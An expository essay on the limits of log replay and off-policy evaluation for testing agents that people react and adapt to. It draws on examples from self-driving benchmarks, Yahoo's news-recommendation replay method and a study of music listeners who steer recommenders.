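# Why replayed human behavior cannot test how humans react to an adaptive agent

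## What a replay test holds fixed

Log replay is a method for testing software that acts around people. A developer records what people did around an earlier system, then runs a new system in the recording to see how it performs. Self-driving companies rely heavily on log replay, and makers of robots, recommender systems and chatbots use their own versions.

A replay test keeps other drivers' recorded behavior fixed, even when the software being tested acts differently from the car that made the recording. For example, a car with recording equipment waits to turn left across oncoming traffic, and an oncoming driver keeps going at full speed because the car is waiting. The developer later runs new driving software through the same recording, and the software starts the turn instead of waiting. The recorded driver still keeps going, and the two cars collide in the simulation. A real driver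 might have braked, but the recording cannot show whether this one would have, because the original car waited.

Much smaller changes can cause the same problem. Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) point out in *SimNet*, a study from Lyft's self-driving division, that if the car under test brakes even slightly, the recorded car behind does not slow down and runs into the back of it.

The agent is the system under test, such as driving software, a robot, a recommender or a language model. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The logging policy is the policy that was acting when the developer made the recording, and it may well have been a human driver's. A person's response rule is the set of probabilities with which they take each action, given what has happened so far. The oncoming driver's response rule covers both a car that waits and a car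 that pulls out, but the recording contains only a single sample of how the driver behaves toward a car that waits.

### Four kinds of test

Tests of such agents differ in how much they let the agent change what happens. In open-loop evaluation, the agent changes nothing. The tester shows it a recorded situation, compares its output with what the recorded driver did, and moves on to the next recorded situation regardless of the output. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) is a public benchmark for planners, the part of driving software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. In its open-loop task, the planner's output never steers the vehicle. A good score means that the planner resembles the recorded driver. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes that driver's path as "one human driver's realization under one interaction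 history".

In log replay, the tested planner controls one vehicle, called the ego vehicle, whose errors can accumulate from one moment to the next. All other road users repeat their recorded movements. Some developers choose this arrangement deliberately. *DriveMLP* (2026), a method for training planners, rewards the ego vehicle by reference to the recorded human path, which would no longer be a sound reference once other drivers began responding to the ego vehicle's departures from it.

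A reactive simulation replaces the recorded people with modeled ones, who respond to the agent as well as the model allows. According to *nuPlan-R* (2025), the reactive cars in earlier benchmarks typically follow a fixed rule that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and the time gap to the car ahead. Real people meet the agent only in a live trial, so only there can people learn anything about it that the tester did not program in.

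| Test | What the agent's actions can change | Source of the people's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop evaluation | Nothing | The recording |
| Log replay | The agent's own position or output | The recording |
| Reactive simulation | The agent's own position or output, and what modeled people do | A model of a response rule |
| Live trial | The agent's own position or output, what real people do and, given time, how they are disposed to respond | The people themselves |

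The terms are less settled than the table suggests. Closed-loop evaluation usually means any test in which the agent's actions change the situations it meets next. Log replay fits that description only partly, because the ego vehicle moves but the people do not respond. Caesar and colleagues call it "non-reactive closed-loop". The European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles, in the text on EUR-Lex, reserve "closed loop" for tests in which simulated objects respond to the tested system, and give a recorded traffic situation as an example of open-loop testing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended those rules in March 2026 without changing either definition. In *MIXSIM*, Suo, Wong and colleagues use "non-reactive open-loop replay" for a test in which the car cannot even carry out its own actions. A developer who reports a closed-loop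 result may or may not have let other people in the simulation react, so it is worth checking.

### Reaction and adaptation

Recorded people fail to do two things that live people do. They do not react, and they do not adapt.

The response rule p(u | h, a) gives the probability of each human action *u*, given the history *h* of the encounter so far and the agent's action *a*. A reaction is a change in *u* caused by a change in *a*, while the rule stays the same. For example, an oncoming driver who brakes for a car that pulls out would, with the same habits, have kept going if the car had waited. Log replay replaces the rule with a fixed sequence of actions, so at each moment the recorded action happens with probability 1, whatever *h* and *a* have become.

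Adaptation is a change in the rule itself, which happens when a person learns about the agent or changes their beliefs about it. Suppose that the automated cars in a town always give way. After a month, a driver who used to slow down at the junction no longer does. The situation and the agent's action are the same as on the first day, but the driver responds differently. The notation therefore needs another term, π, giving p(u | h, a, π), where π is the agent's policy as the person has come to know it, whether through experience, the news or a neighbor.

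(One could stretch *h* to cover everything that ever happened to the driver, and then adaptation would be a reaction to a very long history. The separation is still useful in practice, because a recording of one junction on one afternoon does not include the driver's previous month.)

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports how people adapted to an autonomous car on a simulated road. The car's actions aimed to influence them, for instance by getting them to slow down. This worked at first, but over repeated encounters the people in the online version came to ignore the car's moves, while those who drove in person learned to anticipate and avoid them. The in-person drivers' average progress along the lane was significantly higher in the last encounter than in the first. Some of that gain could be practice, since the researchers acknowledge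 that people may drive better as they get used to the simulator.

The same division appears outside driving. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys prediction models that alter what they predict. One of its guiding examples is a bank that uses a model to forecast which borrowers will default. If the model rates a customer as risky, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank could perhaps account for this reaction by forecasting default for a given interest rate, which amounts to putting *a* into the formula. But customers may also find out that the model exists and change their payment patterns to look safer, and conditioning on the interest rate doesn't account for that change. In the survey's notation, D(θ) is the data that arise once a model with parameters θ is in use. A log is therefore a sample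 from D(old model), while the developer wants a sample from D(new model).

Traffic researchers use "behavioral adaptation" more loosely. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) uses it for any adjustment that drivers make around automated vehicles compared with human-driven ones, which includes both things that the notation above separates.

### One log, two worlds

A larger log or a cleverer analysis would not bring a replay test close to measuring how people react to an adaptive agent. An invented example shows why.

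Suppose a developer has recorded 100 encounters at a junction, and in every one the agent waited and the person went first. The new agent always goes first. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume a collision happens whenever both go.

Suppose the developer could be in either of two worlds. In world A, 90 of the 100 people would yield to a car that went first, and in world B, only 10 would.

| | World A | World B |
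|---|---|---|
| People who went when the agent waited | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| People who would yield if the agent went first | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Collisions in log replay | 100 | 100 |
| Collisions with the real people | 10 | 90 |

The logs from the two worlds are identical. Each has 100 entries in which the agent waits and the person goes. Replay therefore gives 100 collisions in both worlds, but the true numbers are 10 and 90.

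Any procedure that takes only the log as input, however sophisticated, must return the same answer in both worlds, because the log is the same in both. Call the answer *e*. Its error is |e − 10| in world A and |e − 90| in world B. These errors add up to at least 80, so the answer is off by 40 collisions or more in at least one of the worlds. Guessing 50 minimizes the larger of the two errors. Recording a million encounters instead of 100 would not help if the agent waited in all of them.

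Statisticians know the problem from off-policy evaluation, the business of estimating how one policy would perform from data recorded under another. A standard method there gives each record a weight, namely the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the logging policy took it, and averages the weighted outcomes:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ

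Here π is the new policy, μ the logging policy, xᵢ the situation and rᵢ the outcome, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The new agent never waits, so every record gets a weight of zero and the estimate is zero collisions. From the same log, replay gives 100 collisions and reweighting gives none, and how people really behave affects neither figure. The log violates a condition stated in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), which is that the logging policy must have "full support", meaning some chance of taking every action the new policy might take in the same situation. Without full support, the estimate is off by exactly the expected outcome of the unsupported actions, which is 0.1 collisions per encounter in world A and 0.9 in world B. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that even with infinite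 data, a learner who picks the policy with the best reweighted score can still end up with a bad one.

### When the premises fail

The argument applies when the new agent acts differently from the recorded one, people's actions depend on the agent's, and the log lacks the relevant responses. If any of these conditions fails, the conclusion changes.

Replay is hard to beat when the new agent does exactly what the recorded one did, because the recorded people are then doing what they would do. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *ReactSim-Bench*, where they write that if a car exactly reproduces the recorded path, the logged behavior of its neighbors is the closest thing to real driving. Bergamini and colleagues compared replay with their own learned simulation. With the ego vehicle on its recorded path, replay put the other road users exactly where they had been, while the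 learned simulation had them about three meters off after five seconds. But when a stationary car was placed in front of a moving one, the learned drivers avoided a collision in 97% of the scenes and the replayed drivers in none.

Once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, how unrealistic the replay becomes depends on how much the people nearby need to respond. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle takes a plausible path that differs from the recorded one, and kept everyone else on their recorded tracks. The ego vehicle was in at least one collision in 83.46% of the scenes. This rate does not apply to ordinary driving, where much of the traffic is never in the way, because they chose scenes where somebody would have to react and reasonably could.

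People may react differently to a new agent even if it repeats the recorded actions exactly, so that π changes but *a* does not. For example, they may treat the same maneuver differently if the recorded car had a person at the wheel and the new one has an empty driver's seat.

Replaying people's behavior is harmless when their actions do not depend on the agent's. A driver on the far side of a crash barrier, for example, will do the same thing whatever the ego vehicle does. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) study a game in which a player chooses an action each round and an opponent sets the losses. They call the opponent "oblivious" if it takes no account of the player's earlier moves and "adaptive" if it may. The usual performance measure, regret, compares the player's losses with what some alternative would have lost against the responses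 the opponent actually made. This comparison is fair if the opponent is oblivious. If the opponent is adaptive, the comparison pairs its responses to the player's original moves with different moves by the player, which they write "is not a feasible situation". Log replay has the same problem when it pairs drivers' recorded responses with new actions by the ego vehicle.

A proof by Arora and colleagues includes a small example of how much such a comparison can hide. The opponent takes no points in the first round. If the player opened with a certain action *y*, the opponent takes one point in every later round, and otherwise it never takes any. The opening move causes all the losses, but the standard comparison doesn't count them against the player. It holds the opponent's responses fixed, so any other action in those later rounds would have lost a point too. A customer who gives up on a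 chatbot after its first bad answer is a similar case. They propose replacing the standard comparison with "policy regret", which judges each alternative by the responses it would have provoked.

Suppose the log does hold the relevant responses, because the old agent went first in 20 of the 100 encounters, chosen at random. About 18 of the 20 people yielded in world A, and about 2 in world B. The logs now differ, and a tester can use them to estimate a collision rate of about 10% in world A or 90% in world B. Plain replay still gives the wrong rate, because it adds 80 false collisions, from the encounters in which the old agent waited, to the 2 or 18 real ones, for totals of 82 and 98. The tester has to reweight the records, or discard those in which the old and new agents act differently, as researchers did with clicks on Yahoo's front page.

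It also matters that the old agent chose at random. If it had gone first only when the oncoming driver was already slowing down, the 20 encounters would make going first look safer than it is. Logs of this kind are scarce because few developers would have a car pull out at random in front of traffic. Analysts can get steadier estimates by dropping the situations that the log does not cover, but those may be the situations the developer wanted to know about. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that such remedies typically change the population that the estimate describes.

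Even a log that contains both actions shows only how people react to each one, not how their behavior changes as they get used to a new agent. The 20 drivers met a car that usually waits. If the new agent always goes first, people will come to expect it, and the number who yield might rise from 90 in 100 to 99, or fall to 70 if they resent being pushed around. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) models this with an opponent whose behavior is a function of the player's last *m* policies, so it settles once the player has used the same policy for *m* episodes in a row. If people are at all like that, a tester who wants to measure their settled behavior has to leave the new agent among them for longer than their memory lasts. Arora and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee good results by their measure against an opponent with unlimited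 memory.

Live trials are often so brief that they measure only how people react to an agent that is new to them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), an experiment on partially automated driving, acknowledges that its short duration "cannot capture how driving behaviour might adapt over days of exposure".

### Harm that replay misses

Replay overstates the danger in both worlds of the junction example, but it can also understate danger, so it is not a reliably cautious test. Suppose that in 100 recorded highway encounters, the old agent stayed out of a gap in the next lane and the driver behind the gap held a steady speed. The new agent moves into the gap, which is just long enough if the driver's speed does not change. The replayed driver never changes speed, so the tester counts no collisions. If 30 of the 100 drivers would in fact speed up to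 close the gap on seeing a car edge over, replay has missed up to 30 collisions.

Bergamini and colleagues tested one planner in replayed traffic and in their learned simulation, and found that replay both raised false alarms and missed a real fault. Replay produced 60 collisions from behind and the simulation 2. Some of the 60 were false alarms, in which the ego vehicle drove slightly slower than the recorded one and the car behind did not react. Cases of passiveness, where the planner failed to get going, rose from 32 under replay to 124 in the simulation. Part of the rise comes from how failures are counted, since a car that sits still at a green light is hit from behind under replay but only holds up traffic in the simulation. But the increase of 92 is larger than all 60 rear collisions, so this cannot explain the whole rise. In individual scenes, the researchers found that the planner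 would not set off from an intersection while the cars around it stood still. It had learned to move when its neighbors did. Under replay the neighbors always moved off, as they had in the recording, and the planner went with them. The researchers conclude that log replay could not have exposed the fault.

The 124 cases do not show how often the planner would get stuck among real drivers. The simulated drivers had also learned by imitating recordings, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that they shared the same weakness. Some of the cases may therefore be standoffs in which two model-driven cars waited for each other, whereas a human driver would probably have moved first.

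Later comparisons are also mixed. In *AETHER* (2026), switching from replayed to reactive traffic cut one group of collisions, mostly not the planner's fault, from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes. But in *CaRL* (2025), one planner scored higher in replayed traffic, with 90 out of 100 compared with 83 in reactive traffic. *CaRL*'s own planner scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. The two planners are therefore about one point apart under replay and between seven and eight points apart in reactive traffic. A developer could not correct the replay scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each, because the right amount differs between planners.

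## Replaying clicks on Yahoo's front page

One kind of replay provably gives the right answer on average if a few assumptions hold. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) sketched it at Yahoo in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) then worked out the theory and compared the results with live traffic in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. They call it "replay", but it handles disagreements between the old and new systems very differently from log replay in driving.

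A panel on Yahoo's front page featured one news article in its most prominent position. Editors kept a pool of about 20 articles, and a policy chose which one each visitor saw. Yahoo wanted a high click-through rate, which is the share of views that lead to a click. A new policy is hard to test on old data because the log holds a visitor's response to only one article. If somebody saw an election story and ignored it, we can't tell from the log whether they would have clicked on a football story.

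### How the method works

For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed one group of visitors articles picked at random from the pool, which produced a log of about 40 million events. To test a new policy on such a log, the tester goes through it one visit at a time:

1. Give the policy the visitor's details, such as age and gender, and let it pick an article.
2. If it picks the article that the visitor actually saw, keep the record, count any click, and let the policy learn from the result.
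3. If it picks a different article, throw the record away. The policy learns nothing from it and carries on as if the visit had never happened.
4. At the end, divide the number of clicks on the kept records by the number of kept records.

Suppose the log holds 1,000 visits and the new policy always picks the football story. About 50 of the visitors will have seen that story. If three of them clicked, the estimated click rate is 6%. The same procedure works for a policy that picks different articles for different people.

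The estimate is unbiased because Yahoo chose articles at random, without regard to who was visiting. With *K* articles in the pool, each record has a 1/*K* chance of matching the policy's pick, regardless of what the pick is or how likely the visitor is to click. The kept visitors are therefore a random sample of all visitors, and each saw the article that the new policy would have shown. If Yahoo had shown the football story mainly to sports fans, the kept records would make the story look more popular than it is.

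Li and colleagues prove a stronger result that also covers policies that learn as they go. Any given sequence of visitors, articles and clicks is exactly as likely to occur in this test as in a live run of the policy. The proof is by induction. If the kept history so far has the same probabilities as in a live run, so does the next kept record, because the random draw was independent of everything before it.

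An unbiased test is right on average, but a single run can still be far off. Li and colleagues give the example of a policy that looks at its first visitor and, depending on a coin flip, always shows either an article that everyone clicks on or one that nobody does. Its average click-through rate is 50%, but every test gives 0% or 100%, however long the log is. For a policy that doesn't change, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The three learning algorithms they tried also gave stable results. Across 100 runs, each on a random half of about four million visits, the standard deviation was at most about 2.4% of the average score.

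Log replay in driving has no equivalent of step 3, because it keeps the recorded responses even when the tested car acts differently. A tester would make the same mistake with Yahoo's log by counting a click for the football story when the policy picked football but the visitor had clicked on the election story. Li and colleagues discard that record, so every click they count is a response to the article the policy picked.

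A driving tester could also discard mismatches, but would have almost no data left. A car adjusts its steering and speed many times a second over a continuous range, and human drivers don't choose their maneuvers at random.

### What the method assumes

The proof assumes random logging, independent visits, and clicks that do not depend on the algorithm that chose the article. In the notation p(u | h, a, π), the click *u* can depend on the article *a* and the visitor's details, but not on what the visitor saw on earlier visits or on π, the policy as the visitor has come to know it. The method can therefore measure how people react to a different article, but it assumes that they do not adapt.

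Yahoo's traffic did not quite fit these assumptions. On the live page, the best article usually stayed up for a while, so returning visitors saw it again and were presumably less likely to click each time. Visitors in the random group mostly saw something new. Li and colleagues dealt with this by counting consecutive views of the same article by the same person as one view. Articles also entered and left the pool, and Yahoo sometimes forced an article into the top position for business reasons that the log did not record.

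Despite all this, when Li and colleagues replayed a policy that was already serving part of the live traffic, the offline click-through rates were very close to the live ones. This held for individual articles with more than 20,000 live views and for the policy's overall rate on each of the ten days.

They then tested policies that learn. For each policy and each day, they divided the offline click-through rate by the live one. Yahoo's business rules could push this ratio away from 1, but if replay compares policies fairly, any two policies should have the same ratio on the same day. Plotting one policy's daily ratios against the other's should then give a slope of 1. They first compared two simple policies, one that showed everyone the most popular article and one that showed each of 18 age and gender groups its own favorite. Over 16 days in 2009, the slope was 1.019. When they compared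 the first policy with a fully personalized one over 18 days in 2010, the slope was 1.113.

Li and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to business rules and to technical problems on the live site, such as delays in updating the models. But if the fitted line passes near the origin, a slope of 1.113 means that replay biased the comparison toward one policy by about 11%. That is almost as large as the 12.5% gain in clicks that the 2010 paper reported for its own personalized algorithm, which was also measured by replay. Replay was accurate enough here to distinguish good policies from bad ones, but perhaps not to show which of two good policies was better.

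### When the old policy had favorites

Picking articles uniformly at random is hard for a business to accept, because many visitors will see something they don't want. Most logs come from a policy that picks some items more often than others. If the site recorded the probability of each choice, a tester can correct for this using the weights π(a | x) / μ(a | x) from the junction example. This method is called inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity μ(a | x) is the logging policy's probability of taking the action.

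Say the old policy showed sports fans the football story 80% of the time and the election story 20% of the time, while the new policy always shows them the election story. Each election record then counts five times, because 1 / 0.2 = 5, and each football record counts zero times. Write q(x, a) for the average outcome when visitor *x* sees article *a*. The average weighted outcome for that kind of visitor is

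Σₐ μ(a | x) · [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] · q(x, a) = Σₐ π(a | x) · q(x, a)

The old policy's probabilities cancel, leaving the average outcome under the new policy. If the old policy chose uniformly at random from 20 articles and the new policy picks one article with certainty, records where the two choices match get a weight of 20 and all others get zero. If the tester then divides by the total weight instead of the number of records, the estimate is the number of clicks on matching records divided by the number of matching records, as in Yahoo's method.

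The cancellation only works if the log has full support, also called overlap, which the junction log lacked. Even a log with full support can be of little use. If the old policy showed an article to one visitor in 1,000 and the new policy always shows it, each matching record has a weight of 1,000. A log of 10,000 visits would contain about ten such records. One click among them would give an estimated click-through rate of 10%, and a second would raise it to 20%. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, show that the variance of the estimate contains the term π²/μ, which becomes very large when the new policy (π) favors choices the old one (μ) rarely made.

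### The cost of throwing records away

With 20 articles, a million records leave about 50,000 matches. If the true click-through rate is 5%, an estimate from those matches is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points, a small enough error for most purposes.

Replay needs much more data when earlier visits affect later clicks. If, for example, clicks on the third visit depend on the articles shown on the first two, the tester has to match all three articles, and the chance of that is 1 in 20³, or 1 in 8,000. A million three-visit sequences then leave about 125 matches. The typical error in the third visit's click-through rate grows to about two percentage points, so the tester could not tell a policy with a 5% rate from one with a 6% rate. Getting back to 50,000 matches would take 400 million sequences.

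This is also why matching can't be extended to cover adaptation. In principle, a visitor who happened to see the same 30 articles that the new policy would have shown has had the same experience of the page and learned the same things from it, though they might still have heard something about the new policy elsewhere. But the chance of 30 matches in a row is about 1 in 10³⁹.

### How well offline scores predict live results

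Most offline tests of recommenders do not use random logs. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which researchers hold back some of what users clicked on or rated and score an algorithm on how well it predicts the missing part. This is open-loop evaluation, because nobody sees the recommendations. Accurate prediction is also a questionable goal. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) points out that a perfect predictor would recommend exactly the items that people would have found on their own.

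Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) report in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* that recommending the most popular stories performed best in offline tests but worst live on the Swiss news site. Algorithms that profiled readers as they browsed raised the live click-through rate by up to 35%.

Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015) explain the reversal in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*. The offline log contained about 227,000 clicks from people browsing the site without a recommender. Popular stories were easy to predict because many people read them, but recommending them achieved little because people had already seen them elsewhere. The researchers wanted to measure responses to recommendations, and the log contained none.

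More recent comparisons of offline and live results are mixed. *ZoRRO* (2026) describes a news recommender that beat an established neural model, NRMS, in an offline test on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. But NRMS had the highest estimated click-through rate in a six-day A/B test on the newspaper's website, where randomly chosen groups of readers got different recommenders.

*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports a larger test at the German retailer OTTO. Five groups of shoppers, with about 26.5 million impressions in total, each got a different setting of the same model. The offline score was the share of clicked items that the model had placed in its top 20. A 1% increase in that score went with a 0.9% increase in the live click-through rate, but a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. Since all five groups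 used one model, the experiment doesn't show whether the score would predict clicks as well when comparing unrelated algorithms.

Netflix has had good results with inverse-propensity weighting on logs that include deliberate random exploration. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimated how much engagement Netflix would lose by removing particular rows of titles from its home page. They compared the estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed rows. The R² was 0.82, meaning that a straight line through the estimates accounts for 82% of the variation in the live results, though the estimates could still all be too large or too small by the same factor. They treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which limits the weights and makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias. Removing a row is a fairly small change, so it probably gives viewers little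 reason to change their habits.

### Missing data or a different response

When an offline score and a live result disagree, the data or the test design could often explain the difference without users' reactions playing any part.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) isolated this kind of gap in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*. They ranked recommendation models twice, once on an ordinary log with most responses missing and once on a much more complete set of responses. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. One dataset, KuaiRec, came from a Chinese video app that had shown 1,411 users nearly all of 3,327 videos. On KuaiRec, τ was negative under every test design they tried, from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, the two rankings put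 roughly 80% of model pairs in opposite order. On film ratings from MovieLens, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.43.

Users were not responding to a new recommender in either ranking, so user response cannot explain the reversal. Parajuli and colleagues suggest that the reversal may come partly from treating viewing time as a rating and from the lack of time order in the KuaiRec data.

Seemingly minor design choices can do similar damage. To save computation, many researchers rank the item a user chose against 100 random others instead of the whole catalog. Hidasi and Czapp calculate that an item ranked 1,490th out of 10,000 has a better than 90% chance of making the top 20 in this smaller ranking. They also compared a neural recommender with a simpler one that looks for similar past sessions. The neural one was 5.7% better on one accuracy measure when both trained on all the data, but 29.6% worse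 when both trained on only the last 14 days.

Sometimes the live test is the one that gets it wrong. Konishi and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparisons of two fairly similar algorithms using the KuaiRec data. The A/B test picked the worse algorithm in 27.49% of them, while inverse-propensity weighting on one algorithm's log did so in only 9.05%. The reason is that an A/B test gives each algorithm a separate group of people, so one of them can win because its group happened to contain keener viewers. The offline method scores both algorithms on the same records, where keen viewers raise both scores and largely cancel out:

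Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here A and B are the two estimated scores. Their covariance is zero in an A/B test with separate groups, and positive when similar algorithms share a log. When the algorithms are less similar, extreme weights can eliminate the advantage. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) likewise uses the overlap between two policies to make live tests more precise.

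This finding concerns chance error, not whether people respond differently to a new system. Konishi and colleagues' simulated viewers watched as much of each video as the real ones had, plus random noise, whichever algorithm recommended it. Their main experiments also used samples of 50 to 500, while Yahoo's live groups had about two million views a day, and chance error shrinks as samples grow.

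Isolating the effect of user response requires switching it on and off while keeping the data the same. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) did this with simulated users in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* They tested eleven recommenders in six environments, using offline data sampled at random so that no earlier recommender had biased it. In all six, offline scores predicted fairly well how highly users later rated their recommendations, although beyond a certain point better offline scores brought little extra benefit.

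In two of the environments, users started with the same tastes and the recommenders with the same offline data. Tastes stayed fixed in one, while in the other, seeing a topic made users like it more and seeing too much of it in a short time bored them. When tastes were fixed, recommending the most popular items did no better than recommending at random. When tastes could change, it did much better, even though its offline score was very close to that of random recommendations. It had kept recommending the same topics until users liked them, and the average liking for two of the topics rose from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a five-point scale. Another recommender, CF-NADE, did worse when tastes could change, so no single correction would turn offline scores into live ones.

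The researchers chose the equations for how these tastes change, so the size of the effect may be quite different among real people. Krauth and colleagues advise treating failure in such a simulation as strong evidence against a recommender, but not success as proof that it will work. Their simulated users also never try to influence the recommender, whereas some music listeners do so by changing what they play.

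## Music listeners who change their behavior to steer recommendations

Like Yahoo's replay method, many recommender systems rely on the assumption that people respond to the item and not to the algorithm that picked it. For example, their developers treat a like as a sign that the listener enjoyed the song.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by looking for strategic listeners, who respond to one song in a way meant to influence what the algorithm plays later. One participant, who said "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm," gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they hoped to hear similar bands.

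A listener who isn't strategic will respond to a song the same way whatever they believe about the algorithm, and whether or not they expect more recommendations. The researchers therefore changed these two beliefs and kept the choice of music the same.

### Same songs, different descriptions

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions on a custom music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart a song.

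At the start, the researchers told a randomly chosen group that the study was about what music people in general like. They told everyone else that it was a test of an algorithm that would learn each participant's own tastes and recommend songs at the end, which gave only this second group a personal reason to care what the algorithm learned.

In the first session, all participants used the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, the researchers told about a third of them, chosen at random, that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told another third that it would give more weight to how long people spent on each song, and gave the rest no new information.

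The player actually picked songs at random from the same pool for everyone, whatever they pressed. If the songs had depended on earlier behavior, people who pressed "like" more often would have heard different music, and the researchers could not have separated the effects of the belief and the songs.

In the second session, participants who thought that likes counted pressed "like" or "dislike" on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time counted. That is about 1.8 times as many songs, and the coefficients of the study's basic regression imply a ratio of about 1.9. Participants given no new information fell roughly halfway between the two groups.

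These totals could be misleading, because someone who skips quickly hears more songs in five minutes and has more chances to rate one. But a second regression, on the share of songs rated, implies that participants rated roughly 65% of songs when they thought likes counted and 39% when they thought listening time counted. The difference therefore also holds per song, which is necessary for it to count against the assumption.

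Expecting personal recommendations also changed participants' behavior. Those who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and clicked other controls, such as "pause", 6.9 more times. They also spent roughly a quarter less time on each song, as if trying to give the algorithm more information. Because they got through more songs, the share they rated did not clearly rise, so the best evidence on likes comes from the descriptions of the algorithm. Those descriptions had no significant effect on average listening time, for which the promised recommendations provide the best evidence.

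### Steering the algorithm or pleasing the researchers

Participants in an experiment sometimes do what they think the researchers want. A participant who hears that an algorithm pays attention to likes might take this as a hint to press the like button.

Cen and colleagues reply that people changed behaviors that nobody had mentioned to them. Participants who heard about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than those who heard nothing, although their instructions didn't mention the buttons. Those who expected recommendations clicked more on "pause" and similar controls, which none of the instructions mentioned. Each participant also saw only one version of the study's purpose, which made it hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. Cen and colleagues also argue that older and younger people steered in different ways, but this argument is weaker. Among the age differences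 in likes, skips and clicks, only the one in quick skips was statistically significant.

These replies don't fully settle the matter. A cooperative participant might neglect the like button just because they were concentrating on listening time. And if people were steering their recommendations, the description of the algorithm should have mattered more to those who were about to receive some. The researchers expected this effect but did not find it. They suggest that participants already believed likes were the best way to influence an algorithm, so the promise of recommendations made them press the buttons more whatever the description. But some people may also have been trying to help the study.

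People's motive for changing their behavior makes little difference for replay. They gave different numbers of ratings to the same pool of songs because they had heard different descriptions of the algorithm, so ratings recorded under one description would not have predicted ratings under another. The motive matters more for whether people would do the same on real platforms, where there is no researcher to please.

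In a survey after the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described doing so on real platforms, for instance by browsing privately or keeping several accounts. This figure is rough because the question included examples of the behavior, which may have prompted some answers, and because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes similar behavior in studies of TikTok users, who changed whom they followed and what they shared to influence their feeds, guided by their own "folk theories" of how the algorithm works.

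Asking people whether they changed their behavior may also miss some of the effect. Participants who did not report doing so during the experiment still rated more songs when they thought that likes counted.

The experiment was short, and the researchers told participants what to believe about the algorithm. On a real platform, people form their own ideas about an algorithm from what it plays next, perhaps over months, and those ideas may be wrong. Here the songs were random, so participants could not learn anything true about the algorithm by using it. The experiment shows that beliefs about an algorithm can change behavior, but not which beliefs a new algorithm would produce or how long the change would last. Cen and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to higher-stakes settings such as news or labor marketplaces.

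Real recommenders also learn from people's changed behavior. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment on a platform's temporary campaign, which was meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from how users responded, and engagement remained different after the campaign ended.

### Why reweighting does not help

An invented example shows why inverse-propensity weighting cannot correct for all this. Suppose listeners like a certain song 30% of the time under the old algorithm. Under a new algorithm, which everyone knows learns from likes, the same people would like it 57% of the time.

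The old algorithm played the song in a random half of 1,000 visits, and listeners liked it 150 times. The new algorithm would always play it, so each visit with the song gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the others get zero. The estimated share of visits in which listeners would like the song under the new algorithm is (2 × 150) / 1,000 = 0.30, but the correct value is 0.57.

Unlike the junction log, this log has full support, and the weights correctly adjust for how often the old algorithm played the song. But they leave the listeners' responses as they were. Write q_μ(x, a) for the average response of listener *x* to song *a* under the old algorithm μ, and q_π(x, a) for the response under the new algorithm π. Reweighting gives

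Σₐ π(a | x) · q_μ(x, a)

when the developer needs

Σₐ π(a | x) · q_π(x, a)

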